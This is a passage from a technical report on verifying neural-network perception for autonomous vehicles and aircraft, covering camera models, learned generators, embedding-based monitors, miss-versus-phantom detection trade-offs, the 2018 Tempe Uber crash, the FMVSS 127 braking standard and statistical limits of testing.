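A change of viewpoint is easier to describe if we start from the camera's position instead of from an image. Let G(x) be the image that the camera takes when the vehicle is in state x. If we have a formula for G, then the images that show "runway ahead" are simply the images G(x) for all states x with a runway ahead. A requirement on a detector F becomes

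∀x ∈ X: F(G(x)) ∈ M(x),

where X is the range of states and M(x) is the set of acceptable estimates. This is the conformance condition of a perception contract, which engineers can otherwise only test. With a formula for G, it is a property of a function with a few inputs instead of a million, so a network verifier may be able to prove it.

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) gives such a formula for an aircraft approaching a runway. It models the runway as two parallel lines, 3,000 m long and 40 m apart. The camera produces a 16 × 16 pixel image, in which a pixel is on if one of the lines crosses it and off otherwise.

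To use an existing verifier, Santa Cruz and Shoukry turned this camera model into a neural network whose weights they calculated by hand. The main obstacle was perspective, because making distant things smaller requires dividing by distance, which a network of max(0, z) neurons can't do exactly. They therefore described the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image, instead of by its position in metres. This moves the division out of the network and into the change of coordinates.

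What remains is to decide which pixels a line crosses. It crosses one edge of a pixel if its two ends lie on opposite sides of that edge and the edge's two ends lie on opposite sides of the line. Each check compares the signs of two numbers, a and b, which are the same exactly when

|a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0.

Since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), ordinary neurons can calculate this. The camera model needs 68 neurons per pixel for each line, or 34,816 in total. The network that steers the aircraft has only 256, so the camera model makes up most of the combined network.

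The steering network produces a command directly, without first estimating the aircraft's position. For each small region of states, the verifier had to show that the command stays close enough to the one at the region's centre to keep the aircraft safe. This took an average of 76 seconds per region. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report times for up to 500 regions, and at this rate all 4,096 regions in their grid would take about 3.6 days. The search for unsafe sequences covered 20 steps, or two seconds of flight, while the simulated landing took about 1,000 steps. A one-megapixel camera would need 68 million neurons for each line.

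This defines "runway ahead" over pixels with no undefined words, but the runway it describes is a line drawing. The model has no grass, shadows or tyre marks, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that it can't handle noise in the image. The definition doesn't specify how the drawing relates to a photograph.

Choosing a sensor that behaves like the model can narrow this gap. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), which certifies estimates of position from images, also assumes that a pixel turns on when the target's outline overlaps it. It describes this assumption as reasonable for event-based cameras, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness. Similarly, the spacecraft engineers installed three wires to give "separated" a physical meaning.

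The definition also covers only the images that a runway produces. That is what we need to prove that the aircraft responds correctly when a runway is there. Proving that a detector never reports a runway where there is none would require G to cover everything else the camera might see, including straight roads and canals.

### Positions that give the same image

In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues model richer scenes, built from coloured triangles as in computer graphics. In their camera model, the image depends only on which pixel each corner of each triangle falls in. If the camera moves and no corner crosses into another pixel, the image does not change. They call a set of camera positions with identical images an image-invariant region.

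Throughout such a region, the neural network receives the same image and gives the same output. The verifier can therefore run the network once, move the whole region forward by the resulting command, divide the new region by image, and repeat. It does not analyse the network's weights, so this method avoids the usual difficulty with large networks.

The difficulty is that there can be as many regions as there are different images. The basic algorithm worked for scenes of around 100 triangles. Even with a speed-up, this method, from Mitra and colleagues' survey, took about an hour for 800 triangle edges. A single detailed car model in a video game has far more edges than that.

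A later paper by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, replaces exact images with interval images. An interval image stores, for each pixel, the lowest and highest red, green and blue values that the camera could record from anywhere in a region. A modified version of a standard graphics algorithm computes the interval image without listing the individual images.

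However, an interval image also contains images that no camera position produces. Suppose a white post covers the left or right of two pixels, depending on the camera's position. The interval image allows both pixels to be anything from black to white, so it includes an image with two posts and an image with none. If the network steers straight ahead when the image has no post, the verifier finds a collision that can't happen. The algorithm then splits the region into smaller ones and repeats the check until it confirms the collision or rules it out.

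The group used this method to verify scenes with tens of thousands of edges. But the verifier now has to determine what the network does over a range of images, so the size of the network matters again.

Both methods prove properties of one synthetic scene, in which the camera points in a fixed direction and the objects don't move. A proof that a drone avoids every obstacle in a modelled street doesn't apply to another street, or to the same street after a van has parked there. This is less of a problem for a fixed place such as an airport, since engineers can survey the site and compare the model with it.

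### Images from a learned generator

A network can learn from photographs to produce details such as tyre marks on a taxiway, which are impractical to model individually with triangles. Mitra and colleagues describe a study by Sydney Katz and others that used a generative adversarial network to do this for a taxiing aircraft. In such a system, developers train a generator, which produces images, against a second network, which learns to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the generator turns the aircraft's state into a plausible camera image.

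A generator usually has some additional inputs, w, for everything else that varies from image to image, such as the light. The requirement then becomes

∀x ∈ X, ∀w ∈ W: F(G(x, w)) ∈ M(x).

The team connected the generator to the controller network to form a single network with few enough inputs for existing tools to verify. The resulting safety guarantees cover the images the generator can produce.

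To find out how much this leaves out, the study estimates the generator's recall, the share of plausible images it can produce. Recall matters more than realism for a safety proof. Images that no camera would take make the proof cover more than necessary, so it may fail although the aircraft is safe, but if the generator can't produce some images that a camera would take, the proof may succeed although the aircraft is unsafe. With a recall of 95%, for instance, one plausible image in 20 would lie outside the proof, which would place no limits on how the controller responds to it.

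A generated image will almost never match a photograph in every pixel, so to measure recall, engineers have to decide how close a match must be. This decision is delicate because differences too small for people to notice can change a network's answer. A stronger proof could cover every image within some distance ε of a generated one, and recall would then be the share of photographs within that distance. This would be harder to verify, but ε would have a clear meaning, because the proof would cover every photograph counted as a match.

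Also, engineers can measure recall only on the photographs they have. If they collected all of them in dry weather, a generator may cover every photograph and still be unable to produce an image of a wet taxiway.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry object to replacing the camera with learned approximations for a related reason. Researchers have tested these only on samples and can't guarantee that they represent the camera correctly. That is true, but a geometric model also needs comparison with real images before anyone can rely on it. Its advantage is that its own approximations are visible in the formulas.

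A generator can be easier to check if it learns less. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that starts with a model of a perfect sensor, taken from physics or a simulator, and learns only the noise. A generative model handles mild noise, such as blur. For severe noise, such as a reflected lidar beam, a classifier predicts which readings will be affected. The guarantee still depends on the noise model, and the researchers hope to add a statistical bound on the modelling error.

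Another way is to look at what the proof covers. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a decoder, a network that turns a compact state into an image, in case studies that include emergency braking. The method calculates the lowest and highest brightness each pixel can have for a given range of starting states, by solving two small optimisation problems per pixel. An engineer can view the results as a darkest image, a brightest image and a map of where they differ. In the published examples, the differences are concentrated in the parts of the image that matter for the task. If the map showed no variation where an obstacle might appear, the engineer would know that the decoder was missing something.

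In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) verify driving controllers through the compact latent space of a learned image model. They attach symbolic specifications to this space so that people can interpret the result.

### Concepts in a learned representation

We can try to read concepts from what a network calculates about an image, instead of going from states to images. The later layers of a vision network turn the pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, called an embedding. Images with similar content tend to have similar embeddings.

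In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues specified conditions on images that they couldn't write over pixels. They trained an "input property characterizer", a small addition to the network that takes values from layers near the output and decides whether the image has a certain property. For example, we might want to prove that if the road bends sharply left, the network never recommends steering right. The characterizer would decide whether the image shows a sharp left bend. Because it is attached near the output, verification can focus on the last few layers instead of the millions of neurons that such networks may contain.

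Vision-language models allow engineers to state the concept in words. CLIP, for instance, turns both images and phrases into embeddings, and its developers trained it to place images close to their captions. If e is the embedding function, then

similarity(e(I), e("a pedestrian on the road")) ≥ c

is a condition on any array of pixels I, and nobody has to define legs or arms to write it. This looks like the missing definition of "pedestrian". But e is itself a trained network, so the condition holds for whichever images CLIP's training happened to place near the phrase. If CLIP places people in wheelchairs far from it, the specification leaves them out, and a detector that ignores them satisfies it.

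Such a condition can still be used to check the detector. If it holds for an image in which the detector reports nobody, one of the two networks is probably wrong. As with the freight train's two channels, this check works only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes.

The temporal logic over embeddings in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* uses reference images instead of phrases. An engineer supplies a few images R₁, R₂ and so on that show the concept. The proposition is true of an image I if

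min ‖e(I) − e(Rᵢ)‖ ≤ ε,

that is, if the embedding of I lies within ε of the nearest reference. Propositions of this kind can then appear in the usual formulas with G and F. In one example, the reference images show an object that a robot hasn't grasped, and the specification is that this remains true. Over four frames, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. With ε = 0.409, the fourth frame violates the specification, and in that frame the robot has in fact grasped the object.

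Everything depends on ε, which determines where the concept ends. The team sets it with recordings for which they know the truth. One option is the value with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The other comes with a guarantee. In each of n calibration runs, they find the frame that shows the concept but lies furthest from the references. They sort these n distances and set ε to the k-th smallest, where

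k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.

With 40 runs and α = 0.1, this is the 37th smallest. In a new run, the monitor then has at least a 90% chance of recognising the concept in every frame that shows it. The guarantee needs no assumption about the embedding, but the new run must come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a huge ε would give perfect recall by making the proposition true of every image.

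The team tested both thresholds on a simulated car that has to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle.

| Proposition | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | Best F1 | 87% | 83% |
| At the goal | With guarantee | 79% | 93% |
| Near the obstacle | Best F1 | 69% | 94% |
| Near the obstacle | With guarantee | 70% | 92% |

For the goal, the guaranteed threshold missed fewer frames and gave more false alarms, as intended, but it made hardly any difference for the obstacle. Nearly a third of the obstacle warnings were false with either threshold, which would be a serious problem if each one triggered the brakes.

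On three simulated tasks with robot arms, the monitor's average F1 score was 0.817, slightly above the 0.790 of the best competing method. Its scores ranged from 0.961 for picking up and placing an object to 0.593 for sorting blocks. On five recordings of real robots, its average was 0.813, and it got the order of events right in four. When asked directly whether each step was complete, a vision-language model scored 0.390. This was a small model from 2024 with two billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how well a current one would do.

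The team could score the real recordings only because it could also define "holding an object" as a reading above 0.5 on the gripper's own sensor. When such a sensor exists, engineers can use it to find where the embedding is wrong, but there is no equivalent sensor for "pedestrian".

The monitor's one mistake about the order of events occurred in a recording where the embeddings of different steps overlapped. No choice of ε can separate two concepts that the embedding function places in the same region. The developers also acknowledge that people can't yet fully interpret these propositions. Because the logic checks each run as it happens, even a perfect embedding would not let it prove in advance that the specification will hold.

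### Finding out where a definition is wrong

Suppose snow covers one of a runway's two edge lines, and nobody considered this when writing the specification. With a geometric model, an engineer can discover the omission by reading the model. It contains two unbroken lines and no snow, so the proof doesn't apply to the snow-covered runway. The metro engineers' book of assumptions worked the same way, because someone could compare each written premise with the actual track.

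A generator's weights don't show whether it can produce a runway half covered in snow, so engineers have to search its output or compare it with photographs of snow, which they will do only if they think of snow. An embedding is harder to check, because the distance from a snowy image to the reference images may be large or small, and there is no generated picture to look at. Human raters could judge snowy images in an afternoon, but someone has to think to show them the images.

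The definitions that engineers can check most easily are the furthest from real photographs. To cover realistic images, researchers have had to use learned components, which engineers can check only by sampling, much as they would test the original detector. I think checking a generator this way can still be worthwhile, because once engineers have good evidence that it covers the images from a particular camera at a particular airport, they can use it to verify every later version of the detector. If they test only the detector, they have to start again whenever they retrain it.

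How easily a term can be defined over sensor data also depends on the object it refers to. Runways are flat and rigid, and their dimensions and markings follow published standards, so a fairly short formula can describe where their edges appear in an image. For such objects, proofs about the perception component seem achievable within a narrow operational design domain. Pedestrians are harder to define because they have no standard dimensions. A geometric model would have to include every build, posture, coat, pushchair and wheelchair, and any such list would leave out some pedestrians, as a formula requiring two arms and two legs does.

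## Can one detector avoid both missed and phantom detections?

Even with a definition of "pedestrian" over pixels, a detector would have to meet both a requirement to report every pedestrian in the path and a prohibition on reporting anything else. In conventional software the two seldom conflict. A flight computer can deploy the solar array shortly after separation and never before it, because both rules depend on the same condition, which the software can test. A trained detector can't test whether a pedestrian is there, so it calculates a score from the image and reports a pedestrian if the score reaches a threshold the developers chose.

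### Moving the threshold

Write s for the score and t for the threshold. The miss rate and the phantom rate are then

m(t) = P(s < t | pedestrian) and p(t) = P(s ≥ t | no pedestrian).

Raising the threshold t never lowers the miss rate and never raises the phantom rate. If every image with a pedestrian scored higher than every image without one, a threshold between the two groups would produce no errors. In practice, the two groups' scores overlap. If a person in a dark coat at night scores lower than a postbox at noon, every threshold misclassifies at least one of them.

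To see how steep the trade can be, suppose that a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and reports phantoms in 0.1% of images without one. Suppose also that the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. Moving the threshold then gives these rates:

| Threshold | Misses | Phantoms |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower | 0.01% | 4.5% |
| Slightly lower | 0.1% | 1% |
| Original | 1% | 0.1% |
| Much higher | 25% | 0.0001% |

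Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, especially in the tails, but for any detector whose scores for the two groups overlap, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error still increases the other. Better training or a better sensor can move the two groups apart and reduce both errors. The trade-off therefore depends on the particular detector and isn't logically necessary, although training can't help where a dummy car and a real one produce identical sensor data.

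Misses usually do more harm than phantoms, which seems to argue for a low threshold. But pedestrians are rarely in the car's path, so the detector has far more opportunities to produce phantoms. If π is the share of images that show a pedestrian in the path, and C_m and C_p are the costs of a miss and a phantom, the expected cost per image is

π · C_m · m(t) + (1 − π) · C_p · p(t).

Suppose one image in 100,000 shows a pedestrian in the path. At the original threshold, the detector produces about 10,000 phantoms for every miss. Even if a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a phantom, phantoms account for most of the total harm, and a higher threshold would reduce it. This calculation treats every error as a separate event with a fixed amount of harm, but the harm from a wrong report depends heavily on how long it lasts and what the system does in the meantime.

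### How long each error takes to cause harm

NASA's rule for safety analysts is that OR logic endangers must-not-work functions and AND logic endangers must-work functions. If OR joins the conditions that trigger an action, any one of them can trigger it, so a single false reading may start something that must not happen. If AND joins them, a single missing reading may block something that must happen.

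A fire in a crew cabin puts two must-work functions in conflict, because the software has to detect the fire and stop the oxygen supply, but the crew needs oxygen. In NASA's example, the software stops all oxygen injection when two of three smoke detectors indicate fire for five consecutive cycles, so neither one broken detector nor a brief burst of noise can trigger the response. A false alarm is still possible and would cut off the crew's oxygen supply. However, the crew would have about 1.5 hours before lack of oxygen injured anyone, which is enough time to acknowledge the alarm, put on suits and turn on the flow to the suits by hand. Because a fire does its damage much faster, NASA concludes that a "hair trigger" for fire may be acceptable in such a case despite the risk of a false alarm.

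Engineers can set the detector's threshold by comparing how long each kind of error takes to cause harm with how long someone needs to correct it. A system can tolerate many errors of a kind that people can reverse before anyone gets hurt.

Cars offer much less room for this. In the earlier stopping-distance example, the car travels at 15 m/s and has to detect a pedestrian at 26.25 m. If it keeps going, it reaches the pedestrian 1.75 seconds later. Suppose instead that it brakes at 6 m/s² for a phantom, with another car 15 m behind at the same speed. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide about 2.4 seconds after the first one began to brake. Either error can cause a crash in roughly two seconds, so no one has an hour and a half to notice the mistake. The phantom is still less dangerous on average, because it causes a collision only when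 another car is close behind, and the cars' bodies usually take the impact before the people do.

Requiring several consecutive detections, as the fire software does, uses up some of that time. At ten frames a second, a rule that needs five frames in a row adds 0.4 seconds, during which the car covers 6 m, so the first detection must come when the pedestrian is still 32.25 m away. The rule removes phantoms that last a frame or two, but not one caused by a metal cover in the road, which may look the same in every frame.

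NASA also recommends enabling an automatic response only when the hazard is possible. For example, software that deploys parachutes in an emergency need not be active during phases of flight when parachutes are useless. This reduces phantom detections without changing any threshold, if engineers correctly identify when the hazard can occur.

### Joining detectors with OR, AND and voting

Adding a second detector can reduce one type of error, but it increases the other. Suppose two detectors each have a 1% miss rate and a 0.1% phantom rate, and their errors are independent. If the car acts when either detector reports a pedestrian (OR), it misses only the pedestrians that both miss, so the miss rate falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But it also acts on a phantom from either one, so the phantom rate rises to 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2%. If the car acts only when both agree (AND), the phantom rate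 falls to 0.0001% and the miss rate rises to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%.

OR gives a much better trade-off than moving the threshold. In the bell-curve example, moving the single detector's threshold far enough to cut misses to 0.01% caused phantoms in 4.5% of images. OR reaches the same miss rate with phantoms in 0.2% of images.

Three detectors can reduce both errors. With a two-out-of-three vote, the system makes a given error only if at least two detectors make it. If each does so with probability q, the chance is

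3q²(1 − q) + q³,

which is smaller than q whenever q is between 0 and one half. Misses fall from 1% to about 0.03%, and phantoms from 0.1% to about 0.0003%. On this arithmetic, the answer to the question is that one detector can't avoid both errors but three together nearly can.

### Errors that detectors share

As with the freight train's two channels, this arithmetic fails if the detectors tend to be wrong about the same images. Suppose that a tenth of each detector's errors come from images that all of them get wrong, and that the remaining errors are independent. Then one pedestrian in 1,000 is invisible to every detector, and one empty scene in 10,000 makes every detector report a phantom.

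| | Misses, independent | Misses, a tenth shared | Phantoms, independent | Phantoms, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two, OR | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.2% | 0.19% |
| Two, AND | 1.99% | 1.89% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.0003% | 0.01% |

A modest overlap in the detectors' errors removes most of the advantage of voting. Voting still helps, but misses are four times as common as the independent calculation predicts, and phantoms are more than thirty times as common. Adding more detectors of the same kind doesn't help much, because voting can't reduce misses below the 0.1% of pedestrians that all of them overlook. If half of each detector's misses are shared, two-out-of-three voting only reduces misses from 1% to 0.5%.

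Hardware has the same weakness, as the shared converter in NASA's solar array example showed. Analysts found that converter by tracing the wiring, but nobody can find a shared blind spot by tracing the weights of three neural networks.

There are good reasons to expect such blind spots. If developers train three networks on the same images, the same situations will be missing from the training of all three. Different training sets help less than one might hope because, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, developers often have another AI system label the data. If one labelling system overlooks wheelchair users, every detector trained on its labels may learn to overlook them too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a pedestrian being thrown under the car's wheels, which happened with a Cruise robotaxi, as a scene that might defeat every detector. They doubt that any test set would have included it, and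 add that such cases don't seem to become rarer as developers consider more of them.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that groups of different detectors are generally more reliable than their members, but they don't accept that engineers can readily show how much more reliable a particular group is. They don't measure correlations between real detectors, so their argument doesn't establish whether the proportion of shared errors is closer to a tenth or a half.

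A test on 10,000 independent pedestrians can expose a bad pair of detectors much more easily than it can establish that a pair is good. Suppose each detector misses 1% of the pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both detectors should miss the same pedestrian about once. If a tenth of the misses are shared, there should be about eleven joint misses, which is easy to notice. But a test with no joint misses would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a joint miss rate of 0.03%, three times the rate that independence implies. It would also provide no evidence about kinds of pedestrian absent from the test.

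### The Tempe crash

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, cited earlier for inconsistent classification, also shows what can happen when developers guard against phantom detections by delaying the response. The car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the driving system had recorded about her.

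| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
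| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system had registered an object for more than five seconds, so this was not a simple missed detection. But each time the object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and so couldn't determine that it was crossing the road. The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The design also made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it relied on a false assumption about where the hazard could occur.

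The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then held back its braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber did this because it was concerned that the system would detect hazards that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres to avoid them. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator time to take over. The operator was watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about one second before impact.

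After the second had passed, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from her when the suppression began. Immediate braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. But the system also limited the build-up of deceleration to 5 m/s² each second, so removing the suppression alone would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. These rough figures suggest that the one-second delay was one of several choices that together left the system unable to respond effectively at short notice. All of them made unnecessary hard braking less likely and relied on the operator to deal with whatever the system missed.

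The balance was wrong, judged by NASA's example. Waiting for confirmation is reasonable when it takes a small part of the time available, but here it took one second out of 1.2, and the person meant to be the backup got no alert when the suppression began.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could have served as a guard, but Uber's system disabled it during automated driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

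After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, let the car brake hard even when it could only soften an impact, and kept each object's earlier positions when its class changed. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and moved its own radars to another frequency. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, which is some evidence that better tracking can reduce missed detections without adding phantom ones. But the cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where they had much less opportunity to brake hard unnecessarily than at 45 mph in Tempe.

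### A braking rule that tests for both errors

US regulators have written both behaviours into a single standard. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) explains that a 2021 law told the agency, which regulates vehicle safety, to set minimum performance requirements for automatic emergency braking. The result is FMVSS 127. Its text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires the system to work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. The track tests cover narrower ranges, and include these:

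| Test | Car's speed | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead, driver doesn't brake | 10–80 km/h | No contact |
| Stopped car ahead, driver brakes moderately | 70–100 km/h | No contact |
| Adult crossing from the right, in daylight or darkness | 10–60 km/h | No contact |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars, in daylight | 10–50 km/h | No contact |
| Adult standing in the path, in daylight or darkness | 10–55 km/h | No contact |
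| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |
| Gap of 4.5 m between two parked cars | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |

The last two tests are for false activation. A car fails the standard if it never brakes or if it brakes hard for everything. The steel plate, like those used to cover roadworks, is a good test because it is a large metal object in the car's path that the car can safely drive over. At 80 km/h, a car that can brake at 0.9 g must start braking about 28 m away to stop in time, so the system must distinguish a stopped car from a steel plate before that point.

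The limit of 0.25 g allows a compromise in which the system brakes gently when the evidence is weak and hard only when it is strong. With three detectors, for example, one report could trigger gentle braking and two could trigger full braking. One second of braking at just under 0.25 g slows the car by almost 9 km/h, which helps if the pedestrian is real and is much less likely than full braking to cause a rear-end collision if not. Setting the thresholds still involves a trade-off between missed and phantom detections, but each wrong decision does less harm.

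The standard tests whether a car brakes when it should far more broadly than whether it brakes when it shouldn't. Tests of required braking can use any speed within the set ranges, and those with pedestrians also vary direction, movement and light. Tests of forbidden braking use only two scenes, both in daylight and at one speed. All the tests take place on a dry surface, without rain or fog. A system that brakes for the shadow of a bridge could pass every test. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a November 2026 article for truck drivers, reports complaints of braking for bridge shadows and for guardrails on bends. It also describes a federal investigation into certain Freightliner trucks, with 18 complaints of braking for no obstacle, in some cases to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Those trucks are too heavy for FMVSS 127 to cover, but cars pass the same bridges and guardrails.

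The standard is not yet in force for new cars. The deadline is 1 September 2029, or a year later for small manufacturers. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider, obtained only minor changes, and went to court in January 2025, where the case has been on hold since that February. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the main deadline to 1 September 2031. Despite the title, the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the change. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road-safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to everyone on the roads.

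The dispute is about performance, since nearly all new light vehicles in the United States have some form of automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. But in preliminary tests of 2025 models, NHTSA found that current systems have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. A detector has the least time or the weakest evidence in those conditions, so lowering its threshold to pass the braking tests there would probably produce the most phantom detections. The agency is now asking carmakers and the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

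## Do the guarantees hold in operation, and at the failure rates required?

Track tests can expose a bad emergency braking system, but they can't show that one is safe enough for a driverless car, because the acceptable rate of fatal failures is too low to verify this way. For aircraft, Bloomfield and Rushby put the acceptable rate at about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The figure comes from a certification rule that nobody should expect such a failure in the operational life of all aeroplanes of one type, which amounts to between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each.

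Cars in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. At an average of 30 mph, a self-driving car ten times safer would have one about every 33 million hours, a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept this rate. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although about 3,200 people die on German roads each year. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that the target should be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers, which is close to the aircraft figure or stricter.

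### What testing alone can show

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

The table applies this to Bloomfield and Rushby's four levels of assurance, treating each hour as one trial.

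| Assurance | Failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Modest | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years |
| Strong | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |
| Exceptional | 10⁻¹² | 3 trillion | 340 million years |

One failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p, if nobody changes the system in response. Even the weak level is harder to demonstrate than the table suggests, because engineers have to draw the test cases at random from the situations the system will meet, in the proportions in which they will occur, and judge every result correctly.

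Aircraft software reaches the strong level because engineers have good reasons, before any testing, to believe that it contains no faults. Let q be the probability they give to this belief, and let s be the chance that the software, if it does have faults, survives an hour without failing. After n failure-free hours, the chance of another m is

[q + (1 − q)sⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [q + (1 − q)sⁿ].

With q = 0.95 and m = 10n, this is at least 96% for every value of s. Engineers who knew nothing about the software beforehand would have only about a 50% chance of another n hours without failure, and 9% of another 10n. Bloomfield and Rushby use this reasoning to justify introducing a system gradually. If the first few aircraft will fly 10⁵ hours in their first year, 10⁴ hours of testing may be enough for that year, and the experience gained then supports operation in the next.

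Most of the 96% comes from the prior belief and very little from the tests. This is a problem for learned perception, because the developers of a detector usually know that it has faults and can list images it gets wrong. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to "possible perfection", the idea that a piece of software may have no faults. It argues that failures of neural networks are so easy to find that a perfect network for a real-world task seems unlikely. Engineers can still believe that a simple guard may be free of faults, but they have to measure how often the detector is wrong.

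### From frames to journeys

Measurements of a detector usually count single images. To measure how often estimates stay within a perception contract, the set of estimates permitted in each true state, Li and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose engineers draw n independent samples and a fraction p̂ of them conform. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true conformance is then at least p̂ − ε, where

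n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).

For the landing system they chose ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, which requires about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. The measured 92.4% therefore supports a claim of at least 91.4%. (Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues fitted theirs to the same samples. The separate simulated flights are a useful check for this reason.)

The formula holds for any true rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest, so it requires many samples when failures are rare. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 100 times as many samples. Reducing it to 10⁻⁹ would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ samples, hundreds of millions of times more than a failure-free test needs for the same confidence.

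A high score per frame can also mean very little for a whole journey. At ten frames a second, a minute contains 600 frames. If 99% of frames conform and violations are independent, the chance of a minute with no violation is

0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002,

or 0.2%. To get through 99% of such minutes without a violation, the detector would have to conform in 99.998% of frames. In Li and colleagues' simulated landings, 98.6% of estimates conformed, but each flight involved about 1,000 of them. With independent violations, only about one flight in a million would stay within the contract throughout, so almost every flight would leave the conditions that the safety proof assumes.

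Violations in real driving are seldom independent, because consecutive images look alike. Suppose that 1% of frames still violate the contract, but in unbroken runs of 60. An average minute then contains a tenth of a run, so roughly 90% of minutes have no violation, compared with 0.2% when violations are independent. Clustered violations are far more dangerous, however, because a single run of 60 misses can cover the whole 55-frame approach to the stopped car in the earlier example.

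An isolated violation is harmless if an acceptable estimate arrives while the system can still recover. Engineers could account for this by having the requirement limit violations in any short stretch of frames instead of forbidding them all. They would then have to test stretches of driving instead of single images, and a data set with a million frames might contain only a few thousand independent stretches.

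### Conservative models of perception

Confusion-matrix models already account for sequences of errors, but their error rates may be wrong. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses inaccuracies that arise because the rates are estimated from a limited sample and because they can vary within a single cell of the model. Suppose a detector's chance of finding an obstacle rises from 38% at 40 m to 62% at 30 m. A model with one cell for this range would use about 50% throughout, which is too optimistic at the far end, where the car most needs to start braking.

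Cleaveland and colleagues replace each rate with an interval, which they construct in three steps:

1. Divide the distances into bins.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the average detection rate in each bin. For an overall confidence of 1 − α with k bins, each interval needs a confidence of 1 − α/k.
3. Fit a smooth curve of detection rate against distance, measure how much it rises or falls within the bin, and widen the interval by that amount at both ends.

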